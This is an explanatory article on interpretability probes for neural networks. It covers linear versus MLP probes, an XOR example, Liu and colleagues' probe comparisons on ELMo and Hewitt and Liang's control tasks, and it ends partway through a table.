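# Linear and Nonlinear Probes: When Does a Representation Contain a Feature?

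## What is a probe, and what makes it linear or nonlinear?

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of an input from the numbers inside a neural network. The network has usually already been trained, and it stays fixed while the probe learns. In a simple example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), a language model processes "The cat meows for dinner", and a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the model's internal numbers for that word: determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

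Researchers need probes because a network's internal numbers come without labels. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), that training data specify what a network should output but not what each layer in between should do. A probe that predicts parts of speech well may show that the network has learned some grammar, depending partly on the kind of probe. The main division is between linear and nonlinear probes.

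### From a token to an activation vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The first layer computes new lists from these, and each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. The model turns the last layer's output into a prediction.

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a layer as a row of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called a bias and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. One of their example units has the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5, so the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) gives a total of 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU,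 this unit would output 0.87. If its bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the unit would output 0.

The outputs of all the units in a layer form the activation vector, written h. A layer of 1,000 units gives each token a vector of 1,000 numbers. Language models mix information between tokens, so "bank" gets a different activation vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Many papers call h a "representation" without implying that it represents any particular property.

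### The probing procedure

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets the procedure out formally. An original model f turns an input x into an activation vector f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g maps that vector to a label z. In practice the work goes like this:

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay as training left them, and no signal from the probe flows back into them.
2. Choose a property and find labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English with grammatical annotation, and predicted one of 45 part-of-speech tags for each word.
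3. Run the examples through the network and save the activation vectors of one layer, each with its label. Saving them pays off. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could push about 100 images a second through an image classifier, but could read 6,000 a second from disk.
4. Train the probe on the saved pairs. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label less probability.
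5. Test the probe on examples that it did not see in training. A probe with many weights can learn its training pairs by heart, so a high score on those pairs would mean little.

Researchers often train a probe on each layer and compare the scores. The property a probe predicts can be almost anything with labels. For models that read program code, *LPASS* (2025) gives the number of lines as an example.

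The result is an accuracy such as 87.8 percent. Belinkov points out that it depends on the probe, the original model and the data used to train each. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the purpose of a probe as measuring how easily one can decode the property from the vectors, whereas someone who builds a spam filter wants the highest accuracy available. A larger probe may score higher only because it has learned the task itself, and then the score is poor evidence about the network.

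### Linear probes and MLP probes

A linear probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each label, and b holds one constant for each label. A label's score is therefore a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010.

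Softmax is a nonlinear function, but it preserves the order of the weighted sums, so the probe predicts the label with the largest one. The border between two labels lies where their weighted sums are equal, and it is flat. It is a line if h has two numbers, a plane if h has three, and a hyperplane if h has more.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a network of stacked layers, and an MLP probe is a small one. With one hidden layer it computes

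softmax(W2 ReLU(W1 h))

Hewitt and Liang leave the constants b1 and b2 out of this formula for brevity. The full formula is softmax(W2 ReLU(W1 h + b1) + b2). The probe computes its own hidden vector from h, then applies a linear probe to that vector.

The ReLU makes the probe nonlinear. Without it, the probe would compute W2(W1 h), which equals (W2 W1)h, and W2 W1 is just a single table of weights. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use this argument to show that stacked linear layers remain linear. With the ReLU, a single hidden layer with enough units can in principle learn any function, as Jurafsky and Martin note.

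The two kinds of probe also differ in size. For an activation vector of 1,000 numbers and a set of 45 tags, a linear probe has 45,045 adjustable numbers, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, Hewitt and Liang's default, has a little over a million.

Another way to make a probe nonlinear is to use a polynomial in the activations as its score, as Lee and Kondor (2026) do in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. A polynomial of degree 1 gives a linear probe, and degree 2 adds the squares of activations and the products of pairs. On a vector of 1,000 numbers, an unrestricted probe of degree 2 has 501,501 coefficients per label, compared with 1,001 for a linear probe.

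### What Alain and Bengio proposed

The practice of training classifiers on internal vectors is slightly older than the name "probe". Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio applied it to image recognition. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a network to predict the same classes that the network itself was learning to predict. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once.

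Alain and Bengio measured linear separability, meaning how well flat boundaries can divide the classes at a given layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, the probe's error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 on the input image to 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. They also proposed probes as a diagnostic tool. They built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers with a shortcut around the first half. The shortcut let the network learn, but the probes showed that the first half stayed unused.

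The error falls steadily even though no layer can hold more information about the class than the one before it, since each layer computes its vector from the previous layer's. Alain and Bengio explain that a network rearranges information into a form that is easier to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image as raw code. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

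Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes for a similar reason. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so a linear probe measures how close an earlier layer's representation is to one the last layer could use. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Probes with several layers don't have that guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it was too early to use them.

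They also noted that one could train probes on other labels, and described this as asking whether "any information about factor ____" is present in a part of the model. A linear probe can only answer a narrower question, because when it fails, the information may be missing or may be present in a form that no flat boundary can pick out.

### A worked example

The smallest case of the second kind uses an activation vector of two numbers, h = (a, b). Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The property is that exactly one of them is 1, which is called exclusive or (XOR).

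For example, let a be 1 if a film review uses the word "bad" and 0 if it uses "good", and let b be 1 if the review puts "not" before that word. The review is unfavourable when exactly one of the two is 1 ("bad" or "not good") and favourable otherwise ("good" or "not bad").

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property comes down to one score, w1·a + w2·b + c, and a rule that answers yes when the score is above zero. To get all four cases right, the weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

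- (0, 0) must give no: c ≤ 0
- (1, 0) must give yes: w1 + c > 0
- (0, 1) must give yes: w2 + c > 0
- (1, 1) must give no: w1 + w2 + c ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2c > 0. Adding the two "no" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2c ≤ 0. These cannot both hold, so every linear rule gets at least one of the four cases wrong. The rule "yes if a + b > 0" fails only on (1, 1), so the best accuracy for a linear threshold is 75 percent. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert (1969) with the original proof that a single unit cannot compute XOR.

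Standard training does worse than the 75 percent rule. Logistic regression, the linear probe for two labels, ends with both weights and the constant at zero. It gives every case a probability of 0.5, so its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing. A larger weight on a would improve the prediction for (1, 0) but worsen the one for (1, 1) equally, and the same goes for b. Because the problem is convex, this balance point is also the overall minimum. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use squared error as the penalty and also get an output of 0.5 everywhere. In a real sample the four cases would not be exactly equally common, so the fitted weights would be slightly off zero and the probe's predictions would depend on those chance imbalances.

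An MLP probe with two hidden units solves the problem exactly. Its output is

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output | Exactly one is 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

As the two middle columns show, the hidden units send both "yes" cases to the same point, (1, 0), and the "no" cases to (0, 0) and (2, 1). A straight line can separate the "yes" point from the "no" points, although none could separate the original four. Jurafsky and Martin describe the hidden layer as forming a new representation of the input. In a probing experiment, that layer belongs to the probe, and the network under study may contain nothing like it.

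A polynomial of degree 2 also works, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 in exactly the "yes" cases. Suppose a later layer holds the three numbers (a, b, ab). A linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 succeeds on that layer. Because ab can be computed from a and b, the later layer holds the same information as the earlier one in a different form, much as in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers.

### Three claims

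Studies of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of information that is present in activations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what the presence of information allows them to conclude. Belinkov found that authors had taken a good score as a sign of "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining the terms. In the XOR example, three different claims come apart:

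- **The property is recoverable from h.** Some function of the activation vector gives the right answer. This is true of (a, b), and the MLP probe computes such a function.
- **The property is linearly decodable from h.** A linear probe can give the right answer. This is false of (a, b) and true of (a, b, ab).
- **The network represents the property.** This is a claim about the network, and the vector (a, b) does not settle it.

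Everything a linear probe can decode is recoverable from the vector, but some recoverable information requires a nonlinear probe. Belinkov quotes earlier researchers who took low probe accuracy as a sign that the information is absent from the vector. That inference would be wrong for a linear probe predicting a XOR b from a vector that contains a and b, since the two together determine the answer.

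Showing that the network represents XOR is harder. One network might use a and b for unrelated purposes and never combine them, so that only the probe's hidden units compute XOR. Another network might have the same two hidden units in its next layer and use the result to judge the review. Both networks could produce the same vectors at the probed layer, so a probe there would score the same on both.

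Davies and Khakzar describe a strong assumption behind much probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. For (a, b), there are sixteen ways to assign yes or no to the four cases. An MLP probe can learn all of them, so under this assumption the network would represent all sixteen properties. A linear probe can still learn fourteen, all except XOR and its opposite. These include "both bits are 1", even if the network never combines a and b. Using linear decodability as the criterion for representation therefore requires a further reason, such as the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) examines this hypothesis.

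## What did Liu and colleagues find when they changed the probe on ELMo?

When a linear probe fails on a real language model, either the vector lacks the information or the probe is too simple to extract it. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They trained linear probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and then used three stronger types of probe on four of the tasks. An MLP probe raised the score on all four by 4 to 18 points. Liu and colleagues concluded that the linear probe had been too weak for two of the tasks and that ELMo's vectors lacked the information for the other two.

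ELMo is long obsolete as a language model. The experiment is still useful because it changed the probe while the network stayed the same.

### How ELMo works

Before ELMo, most word vectors were static. GloVe, a widely used set from 2014, has one list of 300 numbers for each word, so "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. ELMo computes a word's vector from the whole sentence. Peters and colleagues built it from two language models, which they trained separately on about 800 million tokens of newswire text. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it.

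Both are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sentence one token at a time. At each token, an LSTM computes a new list of numbers, called its state, from the previous state and the token's own vector. The forward LSTM's state at "bank" in "the river bank" therefore also depends on "the" and "river". ELMo joins the forward and backward states for each token end to end into an activation vector of 1,024 numbers. The first half depends on the token and everything to its left, and the second half on the token and everything to its right.

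The original ELMo has three layers to probe. Layer 0 holds vectors that a small network computes from each word's spelling alone, and layers 1 and 2 are LSTM layers. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also probed a version of ELMo with four LSTM layers, as well as four transformers, the type of network behind later language models. The four were a transformer version of ELMo, OpenAI's first GPT model and two sizes of Google's BERT.

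### The tasks and the choice of a linear probe

Liu and colleagues count sixteen probing tasks in the conference abstract, while a preprint of the same paper has seventeen. Most require labelling a single token. Part-of-speech tagging is the simplest. Supertagging uses much more detailed labels, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. Other tasks concern meaning, such as whether "in" introduces a time or a place, or whether an event happened. For example, Jo left if Jo "didn't remember leaving", but not if Jo "didn't remember to leave".

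The remaining tasks involve predicting something about a pair of words, such as whether one depends grammatically on the other or whether both refer to the same person. For these, Liu and colleagues gave the probe the two words' vectors and a third vector made by multiplying them number by number. This probe is linear in its inputs but not in the activations, because the inputs include products of activations, like the ab that makes XOR linearly decodable. The four tasks on which they compared probes all use single tokens, so this doesn't affect the comparison.

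Liu and colleagues chose a linear probe because its limited capacity let them focus on what one can "easily" extract from the vectors. They argued that if a simple model can predict a linguistic property from the vectors alone, one can reasonably conclude that the vectors encode that property. This argument applies only when the probe succeeds, so interpreting its failures took further experiments.

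Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer for at most 50 passes through the training data, ending sooner if the results stopped improving. They released their code as a toolkit, *contextual-repr-analysis*.

### What the linear probe could extract

The table gives scores for the best layer of the original ELMo, a linear probe on GloVe, and the best earlier system without pretrained contextual vectors. All scores are out of 100.

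| Task | GloVe, linear | ELMo, linear | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 90.49 | 97.26 | 97.96 |
| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 83.93 | 95.61 | 95.82 |
| Supertagging | 71.58 | 93.31 | 94.7 |
| Semantic tagging | 80.92 | 93.82 | 95.15 |
| Chunking (short phrases) | 62.28 | 90.04 | 95.77 |
| Named entities | 53.22 | 82.85 | 91.38 |
| Grammatical errors | 14.94 | 29.37 | 39.83 |
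| Preposition, role | 40.79 | 75.44 | 66.89 |
| Preposition, function | 51.54 | 84.87 | 78.29 |
| Event factuality | 49.70 | 73.20 | 77.10 |

ELMo beats GloVe on every task. The margin is smallest for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, where the word alone gives the right tag about nine times in ten. Hewitt and Liang later obtained almost the same ELMo score, 97.2, with their own linear probe on layer 1.

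ELMo also comes within 1.4 points of the earlier best result on four tasks and exceeds it on both preposition tasks. This is strong for such a simple probe, because the earlier systems learned their internal vectors for the task itself. For grammatical errors, Liu and colleagues took the earlier best result from Rei and Søgaard's *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2018), which trains every part of an LSTM network, including the word vectors, while a linear probe can use only what ELMo learned from predicting words.

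Layer 1 gave the best linear score on most tasks, and layer 2 usually did slightly worse. Alain and Bengio had found the opposite trend, but their probes predicted the same classes as the network. ELMo predicts words, while the probes on it predicted grammar or meaning. Liu and colleagues also tested how well each layer supports word prediction by retraining ELMo's output step on it. Layer 2 did better than layer 1, so the second LSTM layer seems to make the vector more useful for predicting words and somewhat less useful for the other tasks.

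### The same vectors with stronger probes

For the probe comparison, Liu and colleagues chose the two tasks on which the linear probe fell furthest below the earlier best, named entities and grammatical errors. They added two tasks that require very specific knowledge of syntax. The four tasks are:

- **Named entity recognition.** The probe marks the words that belong to a name and gives the type of name, such as a person or a place.
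- **Grammatical error detection.** The probe marks words that need editing in short essays by learners of English. Rei and Yannakoudakis (2016), in *Compositional Sequence Labeling Models for Error Detection in Learner Writing*, made the word-level labels. If a word is missing, they put the error label on the next word, so in "she went school" the error is at "school".
- **Conjunct identification.** The probe marks the words in the parts that a conjunction joins. In "she sold apples from Spain and pears from Italy", these are "apples from Spain" and "pears from Italy".
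- **Great-grandparent prediction.** Grammarians draw a sentence as a tree of phrases inside larger phrases. In "the cat chased the mouse", the word "mouse" belongs to a noun phrase, which belongs to a verb phrase, which belongs to the sentence. The probe has to predict the third of these labels from the vector for "mouse".

The first alternative was an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The second was a small LSTM with 200 units, followed by a linear layer. Unlike the MLP, the LSTM reads the sentence from left to right, so its prediction for a word can also depend on ELMo's vectors for the preceding words. The two probes are similar in size, with about 1.05 million parameters in the MLP's hidden layer and about 0.98 million in the LSTM.

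Liu and colleagues also trained a much larger model to estimate the best possible score. It has two layers of LSTMs that run in both directions (a BiLSTM), with 512 units, followed by an MLP. They gave the result for the best ELMo layer in each case:

| Probe on ELMo | Named entities | Grammatical errors | Conjuncts | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 82.85 | 29.37 | 38.72 | 67.50 |
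| MLP | 87.19 | 47.45 | 55.09 | 78.80 |
| LSTM + linear | 88.08 | 48.90 | 78.21 | 84.96 |
| BiLSTM + MLP | 90.05 | 48.34 | 87.07 | 90.38 |

Liu and colleagues name a metric only for event factuality, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100. The great-grandparent task assigns one label to each word, so its score is presumably accuracy.

The score for grammatical errors is almost certainly F1, which combines precision, the share of marked words that really are errors, with recall, the share of errors that the probe marks. Accuracy would make little sense because most words in an essay are correct, so a probe that marked nothing would score far above 29 percent. The appendix also gives a different earlier best for this task, 34.76. Rei and Søgaard's *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018) reports the same number as a word-level F1 score on these essays, for a system with a precision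 of 49.15 and a recall of 26.96.

F1 is also the usual measure for named entities and other stretches of text. *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water* (2019), which reuses the probes of Liu and colleagues on another ELMo-style model, reports F1 for chunking. F1 is probably the measure for conjuncts too, but the paper does not specify this.

### How Liu and colleagues interpreted the scores

A linear probe can score poorly because the vector lacks the information or because the probe has too little capacity. Liu and colleagues used the MLP and the LSTM to distinguish these explanations. Both have far more capacity than a linear probe, but only the LSTM can learn new features from the surrounding words. The two should therefore do about equally well if lack of capacity was the whole problem, while the LSTM should do much better if the vector lacked the information.

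The LSTM beats the MLP by only 0.89 points on named entities and 1.45 on grammatical errors. Liu and colleagues concluded that the probe "simply needed more capacity" on these tasks. The LSTM leads by 6.16 points on great-grandparents and 23.12 on conjuncts. They took these larger gaps to show that ELMo doesn't capture the information these tasks need, but that a network trained on the task can learn it.

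Another way to compare the tasks is by how much of the gap between the linear probe and the largest model the MLP closes. For named entities, the linear probe scores 82.85 and the largest model 90.05, a gap of 7.20 points. The MLP gains 4.34 points over the linear probe, which closes 60 percent of the gap.

| Task | Gain from MLP | Gain from LSTM + linear | Share of the gap that the MLP closes |
|---|---|---|---|
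| Named entities | 4.34 | 5.23 | 60% |
| Grammatical errors | 18.08 | 19.53 | 95% |
| Conjuncts | 16.37 | 39.49 | 34% |
| Great-grandparent | 11.30 | 17.46 | 49% |

The two groups look less distinct on this measure. Grammatical errors fit the capacity explanation very well and conjuncts fit it worst, but named entities and great-grandparents are only 11 percentage points apart, even though Liu and colleagues explained them differently.

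The MLP also makes large gains on the tasks for which the information is supposed to be missing. It gains almost as much on conjuncts as on grammatical errors. It removes about a third of the linear probe's mistakes on great-grandparents, if the score is accuracy. The MLP gets only one ELMo vector for each word, so that vector must contain much information that the linear probe failed to extract. The linear probe's lack of capacity therefore explains part of its failure on all four tasks, and missing information could explain at most the rest.

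### What the LSTM adds

The LSTM probe's lead over the MLP is weaker evidence of missing information than it seems, because the two probes have different inputs. The MLP predicts a word's label from that word's vector alone, while the LSTM has received ten vectors by the end of a ten-word sentence. If the LSTM does better, the other nine vectors may contain something useful that the last one lacks.

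The LSTM's only information about the sentence comes from ELMo's ten vectors, though, so whatever it uses must be somewhere in ELMo's output. The result therefore supports the claim that the vector for "mouse" alone does not contain everything a probe needs to identify its great-grandparent. It doesn't show that ELMo's output for the whole sentence lacks that information. There is even an argument from information theory that a network loses no information when it encodes a sentence.

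The claim about single vectors is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues tried only one size of MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, and a wider or deeper one might have extracted more from the same vector. As with a linear probe, the MLP may fail because the information is missing or because it is present in a form the probe did not learn to use. The comparison with the LSTM makes missing information more plausible, especially for conjuncts, where the difference is 23 points, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

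ELMo's vectors do contain information about other words. Liu and colleagues cite *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which found that a model limited to nearby words could not match ELMo's performance. The LSTM probe may still do better because it learns from labelled examples which parts of the context matter for identifying conjuncts, whereas ELMo was trained to predict words.

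Liu and colleagues concluded that a task with very specific requirements needs a component that learns from context, either added on top of ELMo or gained by training ELMo further. The scores on conjuncts support this advice whether the information was absent or only hard to extract, so the distinction matters little to someone who wants to build a good system.

### How reliable is the difference on error detection?

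Error detection supports the capacity explanation most clearly, but its scores are also the least stable. Layer 0 depends only on spelling in all three versions of ELMo, so linear probes should do about equally well on each. Their scores are close for named entities (64.39, 63.96 and 64.23) but vary widely for grammatical errors (18.49, 8.46 and 13.25).

One likely reason is the F1 measure. A probe normally marks a word as an error when it puts the probability of an error above one half. Errors are rare, so many real ones stay below that threshold, and a small change in the probe's probabilities can considerably change how many words it marks. F1 then changes too, even if the probe ranks the words in almost the same order.

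Liu and colleagues give a single score for each probe, so the 1.45-point difference between the MLP and the LSTM may be due to chance. The largest model, which was meant to give an upper bound, scores slightly below the LSTM. The MLP's gain of 18 points is much harder to attribute to chance. Across all the LSTM and transformer layers of the three ELMo versions, no linear probe scored above 30.80, while the MLP scored 47.45.

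*Context is Key* (2019) also suggests that contextual vectors are useful for this task. It compares several kinds as inputs to full error-detection systems, which reached the best results at the time on a number of public datasets. Like the MLP, those systems learned from labelled errors, so their success doesn't show whether the vectors already represent errors or only contain information that a trained system can use to detect them.

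### Did the MLP find the features or learn them?

ELMo's design shows how an MLP probe might compute new features in its hidden layer. ELMo's forward and backward language models never exchange information. For "apples" in "she sold apples and pears", the forward half of the vector depends on "she sold apples" and the backward half on "apples and pears". A linear probe can only add a score from one half to a score from the other, while an MLP can also detect combinations, such as a certain kind of verb on the left together with "and" on the right.

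This is the XOR problem on a larger scale, with a in one half of the vector and b in the other. If a task depends on such combinations, the two halves first interact in the MLP, so the MLP would be recovering a property from the vector that ELMo never computed. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of the MLP's gain comes from combining the halves.

Another risk is that the MLP learns the task from its training labels and uses ELMo's vectors mainly to identify the words. The error-detection data contain 30,953 training sentences, enough for a probe with a million parameters to learn many common mistakes. Liu and colleagues had no check on the MLP comparable to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced later in 2019 to address this risk.

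They did have a useful baseline for linear probes, an ELMo with random weights that had never received any training. Averaged over nine tasks, the linear scores were:

| Vectors | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ELMo | 52.14 | 39.26 | 39.39 |
| Trained ELMo | 64.40 | 79.05 | 77.72 |

GloVe scores 60.55 on the same tasks. A linear probe can use even random vectors, because different words usually get different vectors and the probe can learn which labels go with which words. In the untrained network, the LSTM layers make this harder by mixing in other words at random. In the trained network, layer 1 gives the best score. It scores almost 40 points higher than layer 1 of the untrained network, which is good evidence that ELMo's training, and not just the probe's, accounts for much of the linear result.

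Liu and colleagues don't report MLP scores for the untrained network, scores that would have helped explain the MLP's gain on the trained ELMo. If an MLP on the untrained network had also gained 18 points over a linear probe on error detection, most of the gain on the trained ELMo could have come from the probe's own learning. A much smaller gain on the untrained network would have been evidence that ELMo's training had put useful information into a form that only a nonlinear probe could extract.

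### Model rankings can depend on the probe

Liu and colleagues found that BERT "significantly improves" on ELMo, and they based this on linear probes. They tried the MLP only on ELMo. On all four tasks, ELMo with an MLP scores higher than the best single layer of the larger BERT model with a linear probe:

| Task | ELMo, linear | BERT-large, linear | ELMo, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 82.85 | 84.44 | 87.19 |
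| Grammatical errors | 29.37 | 46.46 | 47.45 |
| Conjuncts | 38.72 | 47.76 | 55.09 |
| Great-grandparent | 67.50 | 67.90 | 78.80 |

Replacing the linear probe on ELMo with an MLP therefore raised the score more than replacing ELMo with BERT-large did. The difference is small for grammatical errors, where the MLP adds 18 points and switching to BERT with a linear probe adds 17. For great-grandparents, the MLP adds more than 11 points, while switching to BERT adds less than half a point.

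BERT would probably also score higher with an MLP, so this result doesn't show that ELMo's vectors contain more information than BERT's. How much higher is unknown, and it could differ by task. On grammatical errors, a linear probe may already extract from BERT much of what required an MLP to extract from ELMo. An MLP might then add little to BERT's score, and the two models could end up almost level. A ranking from linear probes shows only how easily a linear probe can extract the information from each model, and the order may change with a stronger probe.

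## Does a stronger probe find a feature or compute it?

The MLP's 18-point gain over a linear probe on error detection could have come from ELMo or from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

### The risks of weak and strong probes

Using only linear probes limits what the probe can learn, but it might also miss some of what the network has learned. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made this case for stronger probes in *What you can cram into a single vector*. They built ten tasks for encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, enough to train an MLP with many parameters in case the vectors encode a property nonlinearly.

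In one task, each sentence contains exactly one of 1,000 chosen words, and the probe predicts which one from the encoder's vector for the sentence. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder as an autoencoder, with a second network that had to rebuild the sentence from this vector. The vector should therefore contain the words, but an MLP probe identified the right one only 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for an untrained encoder of the same design. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the autoencoder might store words in a complex form that their MLP could not easily read. If so, even an MLP can be too weak to find information that is there.

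A more powerful probe is more likely to compute a feature itself instead of finding it in the representation. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a vector that preserves the whole input. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of using GPT-3 as a "probe" on the vectors of individual tokens. It could predict almost any property of the text, but GPT-3 would be computing those properties itself. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence about the network when it comes from a more complex probe.

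### How a control task works

A control task uses random labels that the network cannot have learned. For example, if the vocabulary is "the", "dogs", "run", "was" and "long", and the tags are determiner, noun, verb and adjective, the task gives each word one of these tags at random.

1. Draw a random tag for each word. The draw might give noun for "the", adjective for "dogs", determiner for "run", noun for "was" and verb for "long".
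2. Put that tag on every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activation vectors, with the random tags as labels.
4. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| the dogs run | determiner, noun, verb | noun, adjective, determiner |
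| the run was long | determiner, noun, verb, adjective | noun, determiner, noun, verb |

"Run" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other, but its control tag is the same in both. Grammar doesn't help predict the control tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. If it has memorised the tags for all five words, it also gets every control tag right in a new phrase such as "the long run".

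A probe can only guess the control tag of a word that did not occur in training, such as "cats". On the real task it could do better, because the vector for "cats" probably resembles the one for "dogs". The best possible control score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any lucky guesses.

Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags in proportion to how often each of the 45 real tags occurs.

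### Part-of-speech tagging on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo's layer 1:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
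| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tagging task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain in tagging may come from the MLP's greater expressive power. The linear probe also memorises, since it gets 71.2 percent of the control task's random tags right.

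Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, sets a random share of a model's activations to zero at each training step, which makes the model less likely to fit accidents of the training data. Here it slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity, probably because most test words also occur in training. A memorised list of words and tags therefore works nearly as well on the test sentences, so a method that prevents overfitting is unlikely to remove it.

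Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. It raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also helped, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise each word. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was effective too, but Hewitt and Liang had to search for the right strength.

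The last two rows of the table separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of size, because both probes have about 10,700 parameters. The rank-10 linear probe reduces the vector to ten weighted sums and computes the 45 scores from those. The ten-unit MLP does the same but applies a ReLU to the sums. The ReLU adds 0.2 points on the real task and almost 17 on the control task, so nonlinearity can make memorising much easier even when a probe is small. One passage in the paper gives this MLP 45 hidden units instead of the 10 given elsewhere, which would make the comparison less exact.

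### Predicting which word another depends on

The results are less favourable to simple probes on a harder task, dependency edge prediction. The probe has to identify the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In "the dogs run", "the" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" depends on "run". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

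The simplest probe here is bilinear. It multiplies activations of one word by activations of the other and scores the pair by a weighted sum of these products. Hewitt and Liang chose the settings of the "tuned" probes for high selectivity as well as accuracy.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
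| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Bilinear, tuned | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, tuned | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, tuned | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Without tuning, the MLP with one hidden layer does better on the random rules than on real grammar. Hewitt and Liang still see a case for MLPs on this task, because the most accurate probes are MLPs even after tuning. They infer that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. Among the tuned probes, though, only the MLP with two hidden layers is more accurate than the bilinear probe, and it is the least selective of the three.

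Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity considerably, to 16.7, so dropout's failure on part-of-speech tagging does not extend to every task and probe. Selectivity scores are hard to compare between tasks because a probe has to remember one of 45 tags for each word in the tagging control, but only one of three rules in this task's control.

### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Studies before Hewitt and Liang's found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2, but selectivity is higher for layer 2. The table also includes an untrained LSTM that Hewitt and Liang ran on ELMo's layer-0 word vectors.

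| Vectors | Linear, accuracy | Linear, selectivity | MLP, accuracy | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
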